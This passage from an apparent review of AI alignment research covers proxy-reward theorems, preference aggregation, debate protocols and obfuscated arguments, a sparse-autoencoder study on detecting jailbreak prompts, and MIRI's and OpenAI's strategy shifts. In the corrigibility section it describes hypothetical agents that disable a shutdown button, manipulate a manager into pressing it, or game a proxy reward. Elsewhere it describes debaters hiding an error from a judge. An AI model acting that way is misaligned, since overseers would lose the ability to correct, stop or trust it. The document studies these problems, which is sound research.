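This is because a randomized policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards for its answers. If we draw every mixture of the three answers as a point in a triangle, policies with equal reward lie on straight lines. If the lines for the true reward and the proxy aren't parallel, then from any point inside the triangle we can move in a direction that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Keeping the assistant close to a good policy therefore doesn't prevent this. The same argument works for longer tasks, because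 expected reward there is also a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation.

Skalse and colleagues also found exceptions for restricted sets of policies. If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, the proxy only has to avoid putting any two of them in the wrong order. This exception covers a developer who uses ratings to choose between ten finished assistants, but usually not one who trains a neural network, since the network typically outputs probabilities and training adjusts them in small steps.

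The theorem is also weaker than the claim that optimising a proxy ends badly. In the example, always proposing another time gets the highest possible rating, and it really is the best policy. The theorem shows that a harmful switch exists, but experiments are needed to find out how likely training is to make it and how much damage it would do. Großmann cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of a proxy first improved true performance and then reduced it. A developer could therefore stop early. Brcic and Yampolskiy mention *quantilisation*, in which an agent picks at random among its better-scoring actions instead of always taking the top one.

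### One ranking from many people

The calendar assistant has one manager to please. A model that serves millions of people has to deal with preferences that conflict, and one obvious approach is to combine them into a single ranking. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions when there are at least three options:

- The method works whatever rankings people hold.
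- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two. This is *independence*.
- The collective ranking is consistent, so if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is above Z.
- No single person's preferences always decide the outcome.

One proof uses *decisive* coalitions, whose shared preferences always prevail. The second condition implies that everyone together is decisive. Split any decisive coalition into two parts, A and B. Suppose that A ranks the options X, Y, Z, that B ranks them Y, Z, X, and that everyone else ranks them Z, X, Y. The whole coalition prefers Y to Z, so the collective ranking does too. If the collective ranking also puts Y above X, then B has prevailed alone, because only B prefers Y to X. Otherwise, X is at least level with Y and so above Z, which means A has prevailed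 alone, because only A prefers X to Z.

By independence, that part prevails on those two options whatever people think of the third, and a further step extends this to every pair of options, so one of the two parts is decisive. Repeatedly splitting the decisive part eventually leaves one person who decides everything, which violates the last condition.

Researchers have applied this to AI. According to *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), Qiu showed in 2025 that no way of combining preferences satisfies natural fairness and independence conditions under realistic limits on learning. Großmann cites a 2024 finding by Ge and colleagues that standard ways of turning many people's preferences into a reward function can violate basic consistency conditions.

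Every way of avoiding Arrow's impossibility result gives up at least one of the theorem's premises. Suppose five people rank three sets of rules for a shared assistant, and each option gets two points for a first place and one for a second. Three people rank them X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X, so Y beats X by 7 points to 6. If those two people change their ranking to Y, X, Z, then X beats Y by 8 to 7. Nobody has changed how they rank X against Y, but the group's order of the two has flipped, so the method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

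| Way out | What it gives up | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Points for each place | Independence | A third option can flip the order of two others |
| A majority vote on each pair | Consistency | X can beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X |
| Assuming that views lie along one scale, and that people like options less the further they are from their favourite | Working for all rankings | Views may not fit one scale |
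| Counting how strongly people feel | Using rankings alone | Someone has to compare one person's feelings with another's |
| Letting one developer write the rules | The ban on a single decider | Other people's views count only if the developer wants them to |
| A separate assistant for each person | The single collective ranking | The assistants' users may still want incompatible things |

Brcic and Yampolskiy describe Yampolskiy's proposal to give people their own simulated worlds, an extreme version of the last option. Their survey also includes a paper by Peter Eckersley, who used Arrow's theorem and similar results from population ethics to argue that an advanced AI should not have a utility function.

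Gabriel and Keeling, whom Großmann cites, suggest aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. That is true, but it doesn't make the suggestion useless. Countries still hold elections, even though Arrow proved in 1950 that no ranked voting rule for three or more options can meet all of a small set of fairness conditions.

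The number of values matters as well as the conflict between them. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, a paper published by the AI association AAAI, proves a lower limit on how much agents must communicate to reach approximate agreement on many objectives. With enough agents or objectives, no amount of computing power removes this requirement. The paper also gives algorithms that do reach agreement, so the obstacle is the resources required. It recommends agreeing on fewer objectives or ranking them by priority, which gives up the aim of encoding all human values.

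### A claim to have ruled out whole research programmes

In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) makes the much larger claim that every useful universal approximator is full of "catastrophic" failure points. A *universal approximator* is a type of model, such as a neural network, that can get as close as we like to any continuous function if it is large enough. Yao argues that this result rules out debate, AI-assisted alignment research and interpretability, the attempt to understand how models work inside. The whole argument against debate is that it needs universal approximators and that these are supposedly catastrophic.

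The proofs fail at points a reader can check. Yao cites a theorem of Hassler Whitney's as showing that almost every smooth function is dense with singularities, points where its behaviour changes character. But the theorem concerns smooth maps from one plane to another, and the singularities of a typical map lie along curves, which do not fill the plane. Yao also reasons that because a universal approximator can imitate badly behaved functions, every useful one must behave badly. But the ability to imitate such functions does not mean that every useful approximator does so.

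In the detailed calculations, a "catastrophe" is a place where a neuron switches on or off. The network's output changes slope there but does not jump, and this need not cause any harm.

Yao's numbers are also wrong. For an example with two inputs, Yao calculates that the largest safe network has about 0.000028 neurons and concludes that no non-trivial network is safe. Even a single neuron would be tens of thousands of times too large. The formula gives this answer because it lowers the size limit as the disturbance a network must withstand gets smaller, although smaller disturbances should be easier to withstand. Another theorem in the same preprint gets the direction of this relationship right.

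Yao concedes that neural networks are useful in practice and that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe. These concessions leave little support for the case against debate. Debate requires that one side can usually expose the other's errors, not that the debaters be flawless, and no step of the proof addresses that requirement.

*The Alignment Trap*, which Yao released three months earlier, starts from a more general argument. The argument is that people can teach a machine a rule only by supplying comprehensive examples, which they could do only if they already knew the whole rule. If this were right, no machine could have learned to recognise handwriting. Machines can learn from incomplete examples because the cases they have seen carry information about the cases they haven't, except under the no-free-lunch theorems' assumption that all possible rules are equally likely.

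The June preprint reports that a check of its core theorems in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, was in progress. The September preprint mentions no such check, and several of its proofs are only sketches. A check in Lean would probably have exposed the backwards formula. It would not have caught the leap from a bend in a graph to a catastrophe, because Lean tests whether a conclusion follows from the definitions, not whether the definitions match the surrounding text. Peer review does not always catch such a leap either. The paper by Alfonseca and colleagues in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has a correct proof but relies on an assumption that people still dispute.

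### What "not solvable" means

Großmann's argument is more careful than its title, which calls alignment "neither solvable nor sufficient" and sounds almost as sweeping. The paper relies on published theorems, including those of Alfonseca and Agarwal, and proves none of its own. By "solving" alignment, Großmann means reliably building or certifying a system that meets a specified target across open-ended conditions of use. Großmann grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, and that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. The claim that alignment is not solvable therefore means that no general guarantee is available, which Melo and colleagues could accept.

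Some of the theorems that Großmann cites are narrower than the claim they support. Ball and colleagues, for example, constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This rules out an efficient filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't establish whether the models people use are like the constructed ones.

Großmann's stronger argument does not depend on a theorem. A system that fails once in a million uses and handles ten million requests a day will fail about ten times a day, and a single failure may spread if the system can copy itself. Near-perfect alignment may therefore not be good enough. But failure rates can fall, and at one failure in a billion uses, the same system would fail about once in a hundred days. Impossibility proofs do not establish how low the rate has to be, which depends on how bad each failure is.

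Großmann also considers *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee. The objection is that the guarantee holds only if the world model and the specification are good enough, which is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. For a narrow task, though, engineers can compare the world model's predictions with what happens and correct the model when it is wrong.

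## Lines of work stopped by a counterexample or a failed experiment

Yao's proof gives no good reason to drop debate, but debate had run into trouble five years earlier, when people tried it. Alignment work often stalls because of a counterexample or a negative result rather than a proof. Either one rules out only a single design, setting or measure of success. Researchers have since returned to debate with new rules and to the problem of shutting AI systems down with new designs. Others have kept working on sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading a model's internal activity, after one leading team moved away from them.

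### Arguments with an error nobody can find

In the version of debate that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI debaters split the disputed claim into smaller ones, choose one to argue about, and repeat this until they reach a claim that a human judge can check. Irving and his co-authors proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with little time can settle a very large class of problems this way, including some with impossibly long justifications.

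In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people were both the debaters and the judges. Paid debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges probably could not work out the answers alone. Dishonest debaters kept finding new tricks, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them. For example, when a debater used vague words and later claimed to have meant something else, the researchers let the opponent question one of that debater's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

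One trick still worked after all the changes. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. She picks another claim, A, which is as likely to be true as false and which neither debater can check. She then argues that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. One of these two statements must be wrong, but her opponent can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. She splits each statement the same way, which gives four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements and still only one error. Her opponent knows that F is false and so one of the statements must be wrong, but a judge who checks a statement at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it.

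Barnes and Christiano called this an *obfuscated argument*. It is hard to ban because honest arguments can look the same to the judge, who in both cases sees a long argument that one debater calls very probably sound and the other calls very probably flawed. A true answer to a physics problem may also need a long chain of steps that all have to be right. The honest arguments Barnes and Christiano wrote out already had about 30 statements with less than half of the structure filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident in a single statement to side with the honest debater on it.

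"We don't have a fix," the researchers wrote, but they thought debate could still be trusted for arguments short enough to check thoroughly and for arguments that stay correct unless they contain many errors. They also believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either type of argument. Their evidence came from human debaters and one subject area. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the hidden errors, the team replied that it had not tested this systematically.

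The experiment showed that debate failed in one setting, where the debaters had similar abilities and the argument was long and fragile. It did not show that debate fails on other questions or that no set of rules could help.

### A new protocol and its conditions

One way around the problem is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. In 2024, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proposed rules that do this, under which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation even against an opponent that uses far more. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that people can follow may be too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

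Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the method of splitting claims but gave the debaters different jobs:

1. The prover, Alice, splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. He does not have to find the error.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim.
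4. In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his previous one in the direction she named, and loses if they conflict in the other direction. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

The stakes rise each round. If Alice tells the truth and Bob keeps denying it, he must eventually contradict himself or disagree with the human judge, and Alice then gains more than she lost earlier. If Alice uses the trick with A and F, Bob can spread his doubt evenly over her subclaims. She doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't reliably say which of his probabilities are too high, and she earns almost nothing from later rounds.

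The proof that honesty is rewarded rests on several conditions, mainly *stability*, which limits how much small errors in subclaims may affect the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the published studies support a drug. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority. If each has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance of changing, so the argument's stability parameter, ρ, is 4. An argument with 99 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 99, because a 1 percent chance of error at each step can add up to a 99 percent chance that at least one step is wrong.

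Alice must also know the answers to her own subclaims, and the final human judgement must be sound. Bob needs to know roughly what Alice knows. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving wrote that a much stronger Alice could steer the argument to places Bob can't defend. Bob also needs enough computing power. The proven bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the protocol needs to split claims into only a few subclaims per round.

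An honest prover with only a fragile argument will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safe, since the protocol rejects a true answer instead of accepting a false one, but the protocol therefore does not cover the class of arguments that caused the trouble in 2020. In the same discussion, Barnes said she was impressed by the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved her original examples, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed that the paper should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

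An earlier version of the proof had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now among the proof's authors, found and corrected the error.

Another question is how often people can find stable arguments. Independent evidence is one source of them, since several separate studies can outvote a mistaken one. But ten studies that rely on the same faulty data set can all be wrong together. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a post whose author says no specialist has checked it, examines what happens when evidence only looks independent in this way. The concern is reasonable, and the protocol's inventors had raised it themselves.

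*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the protocol. Alice now says which of her subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to examine. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when in fact most do not. At least 17 of her 66 must then be false, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one at random. If she claims only 50 of 99, a single error would change the majority, so Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question, not just on average.

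If every claim is split in this way through five levels, Bob catches a lie in at least about one debate in a thousand. Checking every branch would require examining about 9.5 billion claims. A fragile chain of 99 steps doesn't allow this reduction in checking, because ρ is as large as the number of steps.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problem if it treats human judgement as a *black box*, meaning that it can ask a person questions and receive answers but cannot use anything else about how the person reaches them. Part of what began as an experimental finding is now an impossibility result, and a protocol that does substantially better would have to use more than the person's answers. In 2025, Barnes had already expressed hope for a protocol that could recognise when debaters understand an argument well enough to say which part would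 contain an error, as mathematicians often can with a proposed lemma.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments that recorded what judges believed before each debate, to avoid crediting debate with knowledge the judges already had. Debate improved people's judgements, while for weaker language models the effect ranged from a significant improvement to a decline. This is encouraging for debate with human judges, but it doesn't answer Barnes and Christiano. Irving thinks that most experiments since 2020 have been too small or too limited to detect obfuscated arguments.

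### Sparse autoencoders and the harmful-intent test

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers as it computes an answer, and a single number in a list rarely has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild these lists by combining a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each pattern, or *latent*, would correspond to one recognisable concept, so that they could see which concepts a model was using and perhaps detect a plan to deceive someone.

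Many interpretability researchers have worked on sparse autoencoders, but nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a model to compare the latents with. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task, and published the results in 2025.

The task was to recognise prompts from users who want to do harm. The team used the numbers from the twentieth layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests with *jailbreaks*, text that tricks a model into complying, and harmless prompts that quoted a harmful request, for example to ask how many words it contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, whose jailbreaks and harmless framings had not appeared in training.

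They compared a *linear probe* with classifiers that could use only one latent or up to 50. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer, with weights fitted to the training examples. The team expected the probe to do better on familiar prompts and the latents to do better on new ones, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

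They found the opposite. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on new ones. A classifier using a single latent could not fit the training set. One using about twenty latents could, but it did worse than the linear probe on new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. When the team gave a linear probe the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original numbers, its score dropped by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by about 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

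As a test of autoencoders, this has two weaknesses. The probe scored 0.999, so the latents could at best have achieved a near tie. The test was still informative, because the team had said beforehand that a near tie would count as a good sign. The autoencoders had also helped the linear probe. One of the best latents responded to question marks, which showed the team that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, and the linear probe would probably have learned them otherwise.

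It is also unclear why the autoencoders failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The autoencoders may not have learned the right concepts, or may have captured accidental patterns as readily as real ones. The team admitted that, in hindsight, they were not sure even a perfect autoencoder should have won. The researcher Sam Marks went further and argued that the experiment actually tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few concepts, which he considers a question about interpretability in general. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that the gap was a bad sign whatever its cause, because a tool meant to find a model's concepts should find one that people care about. Nanda's point is fair for anyone deciding whether to use today's autoencoders, but Marks is right that the result is weak evidence about what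 better ones could do.

Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority only partly because of this experiment, whose results they described as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups had reported failures when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or to steer them. The autoencoders also had known defects, and the few clear successes were on rather artificial tasks. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if the tool were a great advance, good uses should not be so hard to find. They kept autoencoders for debugging and for generating hypotheses. Unlike most teams that stop a line of work, they published what might make them resume it, which was an important and tractable direction or real progress on the core defects.

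*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that probes built on autoencoders rarely beat other methods, this time over a wide range of data sets. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both studies, so the two are not fully independent evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues repeatedly saw promising results disappear once they found a strong competing method, but they wrote that they could not discount the usefulness of autoencoders on other tasks. A group at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biology-related misuse.

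Other researchers kept working on sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial data whose components were known, since there is no list of the true concepts in a real model. The autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of the components. This tests the original hope more directly than the harmful-intent task did, and the result is worse for it, although real models may not store their concepts the way the artificial data did. Anthropic published work that uses a related kind of dictionary to trace the steps of a model's computation, and one participant in the discussion of the DeepMind results liked it as a source of hypotheses.

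Several of the DeepMind researchers moved to what they call pragmatic interpretability, which applies simple tools such as linear probes directly to safety problems. The failed experiment contributed to the move by showing, to the team's surprise, how well simple probes detect harmful requests. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work on this approach full-time.

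The DeepMind result rules out one use of autoencoders of the kind available in 2025, detecting harmful intent in one model from a few latents. Someone who wants a classifier that takes little compute for a known kind of misuse should try a linear probe first. The result hardly bears on the search for problems that nobody has thought of yet, because fitting a linear probe requires examples of the problem.

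### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

A corrigible agent accepts correction and lets people shut it down. This is hard to arrange because an agent pursuing almost any goal will get less done if someone switches it off. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied a small version of the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). Their agent has a shutdown button. It should stop when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent people from pressing it nor get them to press it. Any new systems it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should do its job well.

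Suppose the calendar assistant has such a button. The obvious design gives it one reward function for normal work and switches to another, which rewards stopping, when the manager presses the button. If the assistant expects 10 points from working and 4 from stopping, it gains by disabling the button. If it expects more from stopping, it gains by annoying the manager until she presses the button.

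Armstrong had proposed a remedy called *utility indifference*, in which the designers top up the reward for stopping. With a top-up of 6 points, the assistant expects 10 whether or not it is stopped, so it has no reason to interfere. But the right top-up depends on what the assistant does beforehand, and the simplest way to calculate it creates a new problem. Suppose the assistant is waiting to hear whether a conference will go ahead. Its day will be worth 10 points if the conference happens and 2 if it is cancelled, and both are equally likely, so the average is 6. If the assistant arranges for someone to press the button whenever the conference is cancelled, the days without a press will all be worth 10 points, and the top-up will raise the other days to 10 as well. The assistant gains 4 points on average by arranging these shutdowns.

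The designers can prevent this by basing the top-up on what would have happened if something had blocked the press, instead of on the days when nobody pressed. The assistant then gains nothing from managing the news, but it plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to repair a broken button or spend effort making a new assistant obey the button.

These failures show only that particular designs don't work, and the four researchers claimed no more than that. They reported that no proposal had yet been shown to meet all their requirements and called the problem "wide-open".

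The philosopher Elliott Thornley came closer to an impossibility result in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He proved three theorems that together suggest agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the shutdown button being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. One condition is that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

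An agent that is indifferent between two options stops being indifferent as soon as one of them gets slightly better. Suppose the calendar assistant is indifferent between stopping at noon with five meetings arranged and running until evening with eight. If it likes arranging meetings, it prefers running until evening with nine to running until evening with eight. If its preferences are consistent, it also prefers running until evening with nine to stopping at noon with five. Whenever nine meetings are possible, it therefore has a reason to keep the button from being pressed at noon.

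Thornley uses the theorems as a guide to what to change, and proposes giving up completeness. The assistant would prefer more meetings to fewer when the shutdown time is the same, but would have no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times. A ninth meeting would not change that, so the assistant would have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown from noon to evening. Thornley and several co-authors then trained simple agents in small grid worlds with a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing the same running time. The agents learned to work effectively for each running time and to choose between running times roughly at random. This is evidence that training can produce such preferences in a simple agent, but not that they would persist in a highly capable one.

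The 2015 designs tried to balance the reward for working against the reward for stopping. Aran Nayebi's 2025 paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of importance. Deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness and low impact all come before the task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh obedience. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a simple game with an off switch. Nayebi also proves that the chance of a violation stays bounded over many steps, and in agents that create other agents, even if the agent has learned the objectives with some error.

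The guarantee depends on how small that error is, which shifts much of the difficulty to teaching a system what deference and low impact mean. Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility after an attacker has modified it. The proof uses the halting problem. Like the proof about perfect harm checkers, it does not rule out checking a particular system. Nayebi shows that such checks are possible for agents that run for a limited time.

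Between 2015 and 2025, researchers showed that several designs fail and that a class of agents with complete preferences will tend to interfere with the shutdown button. They also proposed two designs to which those objections don't apply. None of these results proves that the problem is impossible to solve, and whether anyone can train a capable model to fit either design is an open experimental question.

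## Lines of work given up without an answer

When Smith and colleagues moved away from sparse autoencoders, they published the experiment that had disappointed them, so other researchers could debate what it showed. Many lines of work are abandoned without a published experiment like this, because the people involved run out of something they need or lose interest before anyone has shown whether the approach works. The calendar group could have abandoned its assistant for any of the reasons below.

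| Ground | How it might stop the calendar assistant | What would have had to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The deadline arrives while the group is still preparing the data | A later deadline or an earlier start |
| Skill | Nobody in the group can get the learning algorithm to run reliably | A colleague who had built one before |
| Computing power | The method needs thousands of calendars, and the group's machines can handle fifty | More or cheaper machines |
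| Money | The grant ends | Another year's salaries |
| People leaving | The only person who understands the code takes another job | She stays, or leaves notes that a successor can use |
| Change of priorities | The funder decides that medical AI matters more | A funder who still wants the assistant |
| Private judgement of low promise | The group comes to feel that the method will never work, without a test that shows it | An encouraging result, or someone else making the judgement |

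Most of these reasons for stopping are shortages, and the work might have continued with more of whatever ran short. A private judgement that an approach won't work is a claim about the approach itself. It may well be right, since experienced researchers often sense that a method is going nowhere before they can prove it, but outsiders have no proof or experiment to check.

Some alignment researchers expect dangerous AI systems within about a decade, so they may drop an approach even if they think it would succeed in thirty years.

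### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has changed course several times. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. From 2013 it focused on *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. It began a new programme in 2017, but three years later its leaders gave it up as their main effort.

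*2018 Update* (Nate Soares, 2018) outlined the programme. Developers mostly build modern AI with gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little to improve its outputs, and the network may work well even though nobody understands how. Soares and his colleagues wanted a different foundation, as widely applicable but transparent and easier to align from the start. They also hoped to identify parts of thinking that people could follow as thinking, and to experiment on deeper alignment problems than researchers had so far turned into software.

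MIRI did not expect useful products soon. It was aiming for what Soares calls *deconfusion*, the ability to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, Soares was puzzled about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty he had learned the concepts mathematicians had developed for such questions. MIRI wanted to do the same for ideas such as aiming an AI system at a goal. This made progress hard to measure, and Soares wrote that people would have to judge it mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. He was still optimistic, and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

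Two years later he wrote, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard or whether the underlying theory was flawed. Better engineering or another team might have fixed bad execution, and a very hard subject would have needed more years or people, but none of these would have helped if the theory was wrong.

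Soares was more definite about the pace. He thought the work was moving too slowly for the time left before someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system as capable as a person. He argued that researchers with a deadline do better to give up slow work and look for something with a real chance of success. Someone who expected AGI much later could have accepted everything he reported and continued the work.

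MIRI does not seem to have been held back by a lack of money. It received about $6.4 million in 2020 and chose not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter because its plans were unsettled. Research staff may have been harder to find. MIRI aimed to hire ten in 2018 and 2019, and reported a gain of two in its 2018 fundraising post. Soares did not list a shortage of staff among the causes.

MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about the programme but no more hopeful about other approaches. They reported that living and working in small groups in quiet places during the pandemic had sped up their research decisions, including the decision to change course. MIRI published little about what it had learned, and did not describe the designs it had tried, the experiments it had run or the point at which the work got stuck.

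This followed from MIRI's 2018 decision to keep most of its results internal unless it had a particular reason to release them. Soares worried that ideas that make alignment easier might also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Some ideas carry little risk of this. Interval arithmetic, which gives an upper and a lower bound for a result instead of one rounded number, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory can't sort photographs by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which of these a new idea would resemble, so it preferred to wait. Its researchers also found that they thought more freely when nobody expected them to share their ideas.

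Soares expected MIRI to lose recruits, collaborators, feedback and donations because of the policy. He also saw that outsiders might waste time rediscovering MIRI's findings, but he did not mention that they might repeat its failures.

Nine days after the 2020 account, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the institute was scaling back the work because it had made less concrete progress than expected. That is accurate, but the newsletter omits the deadline and Soares's uncertainty about the cause, so a reader could easily mistake it for a judgment on the approach.

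The work wound down gradually. Some staff left, others moved to different experiments, and a few tried to rescue the 2017 ideas, which MIRI still supported on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. The decision did not end MIRI's agent foundations research, which had continued alongside the newer programme. In 2020, for example, Scott Garrabrant published a new mathematical framework for describing agents.

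In 2023, MIRI shifted its strategy towards policy and public communication, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon explains that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that politicians and the public had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than it had expected. In a poll of most of its researchers that autumn, the median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years. Research remained an objective, though probably a lower priority. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that in the longer term MIRI could contribute more through research than through campaigning.

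MIRI's leaders judged that researchers had too little time to solve alignment, so their immediate aim became to gain more time. MIRI had not concluded that alignment is impossible.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then use vast amounts of computing power to expand its work and align stronger systems step by step.

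The team would have to make the automated researcher trustworthy before relying on it. The team planned to have AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

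The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*).

Leike gave his reasons for resigning in a series of posts, collected in the forum thread *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* that week. He wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities. He thought it should put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that crucial research was getting harder to do. He called the problems hard but did not say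 that the team's approach had failed.

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that its compute never came close to 20 percent, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more processors. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

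OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. If the company had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the team might have expected 20,000 of them for all four years, 5,000 for all four years (since 5 percent a year adds up to 20 percent), or 1,000 for three years and 17,000 in the last. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* found that the team received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. That share would not yet have broken the promise when the team closed if OpenAI had planned to leave most of the compute until the fourth year, but few readers of the announcement can have understood it that way.

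Office politics may also have mattered. In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never worked at the company again. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute became worse after this. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to win it a larger share. If these sources are right, the team might have carried on under a leader whom the executives trusted. Another source said the trouble had been there from the start. That would mean even Sutskever's influence had not been enough, and the team could have carried on only if the executives had wanted the work more.

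OpenAI said it had folded its researchers on aligning superintelligence into its broader research arm, Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. It did not announce that it had given up on the problem. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by calling for tight feedback and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe.

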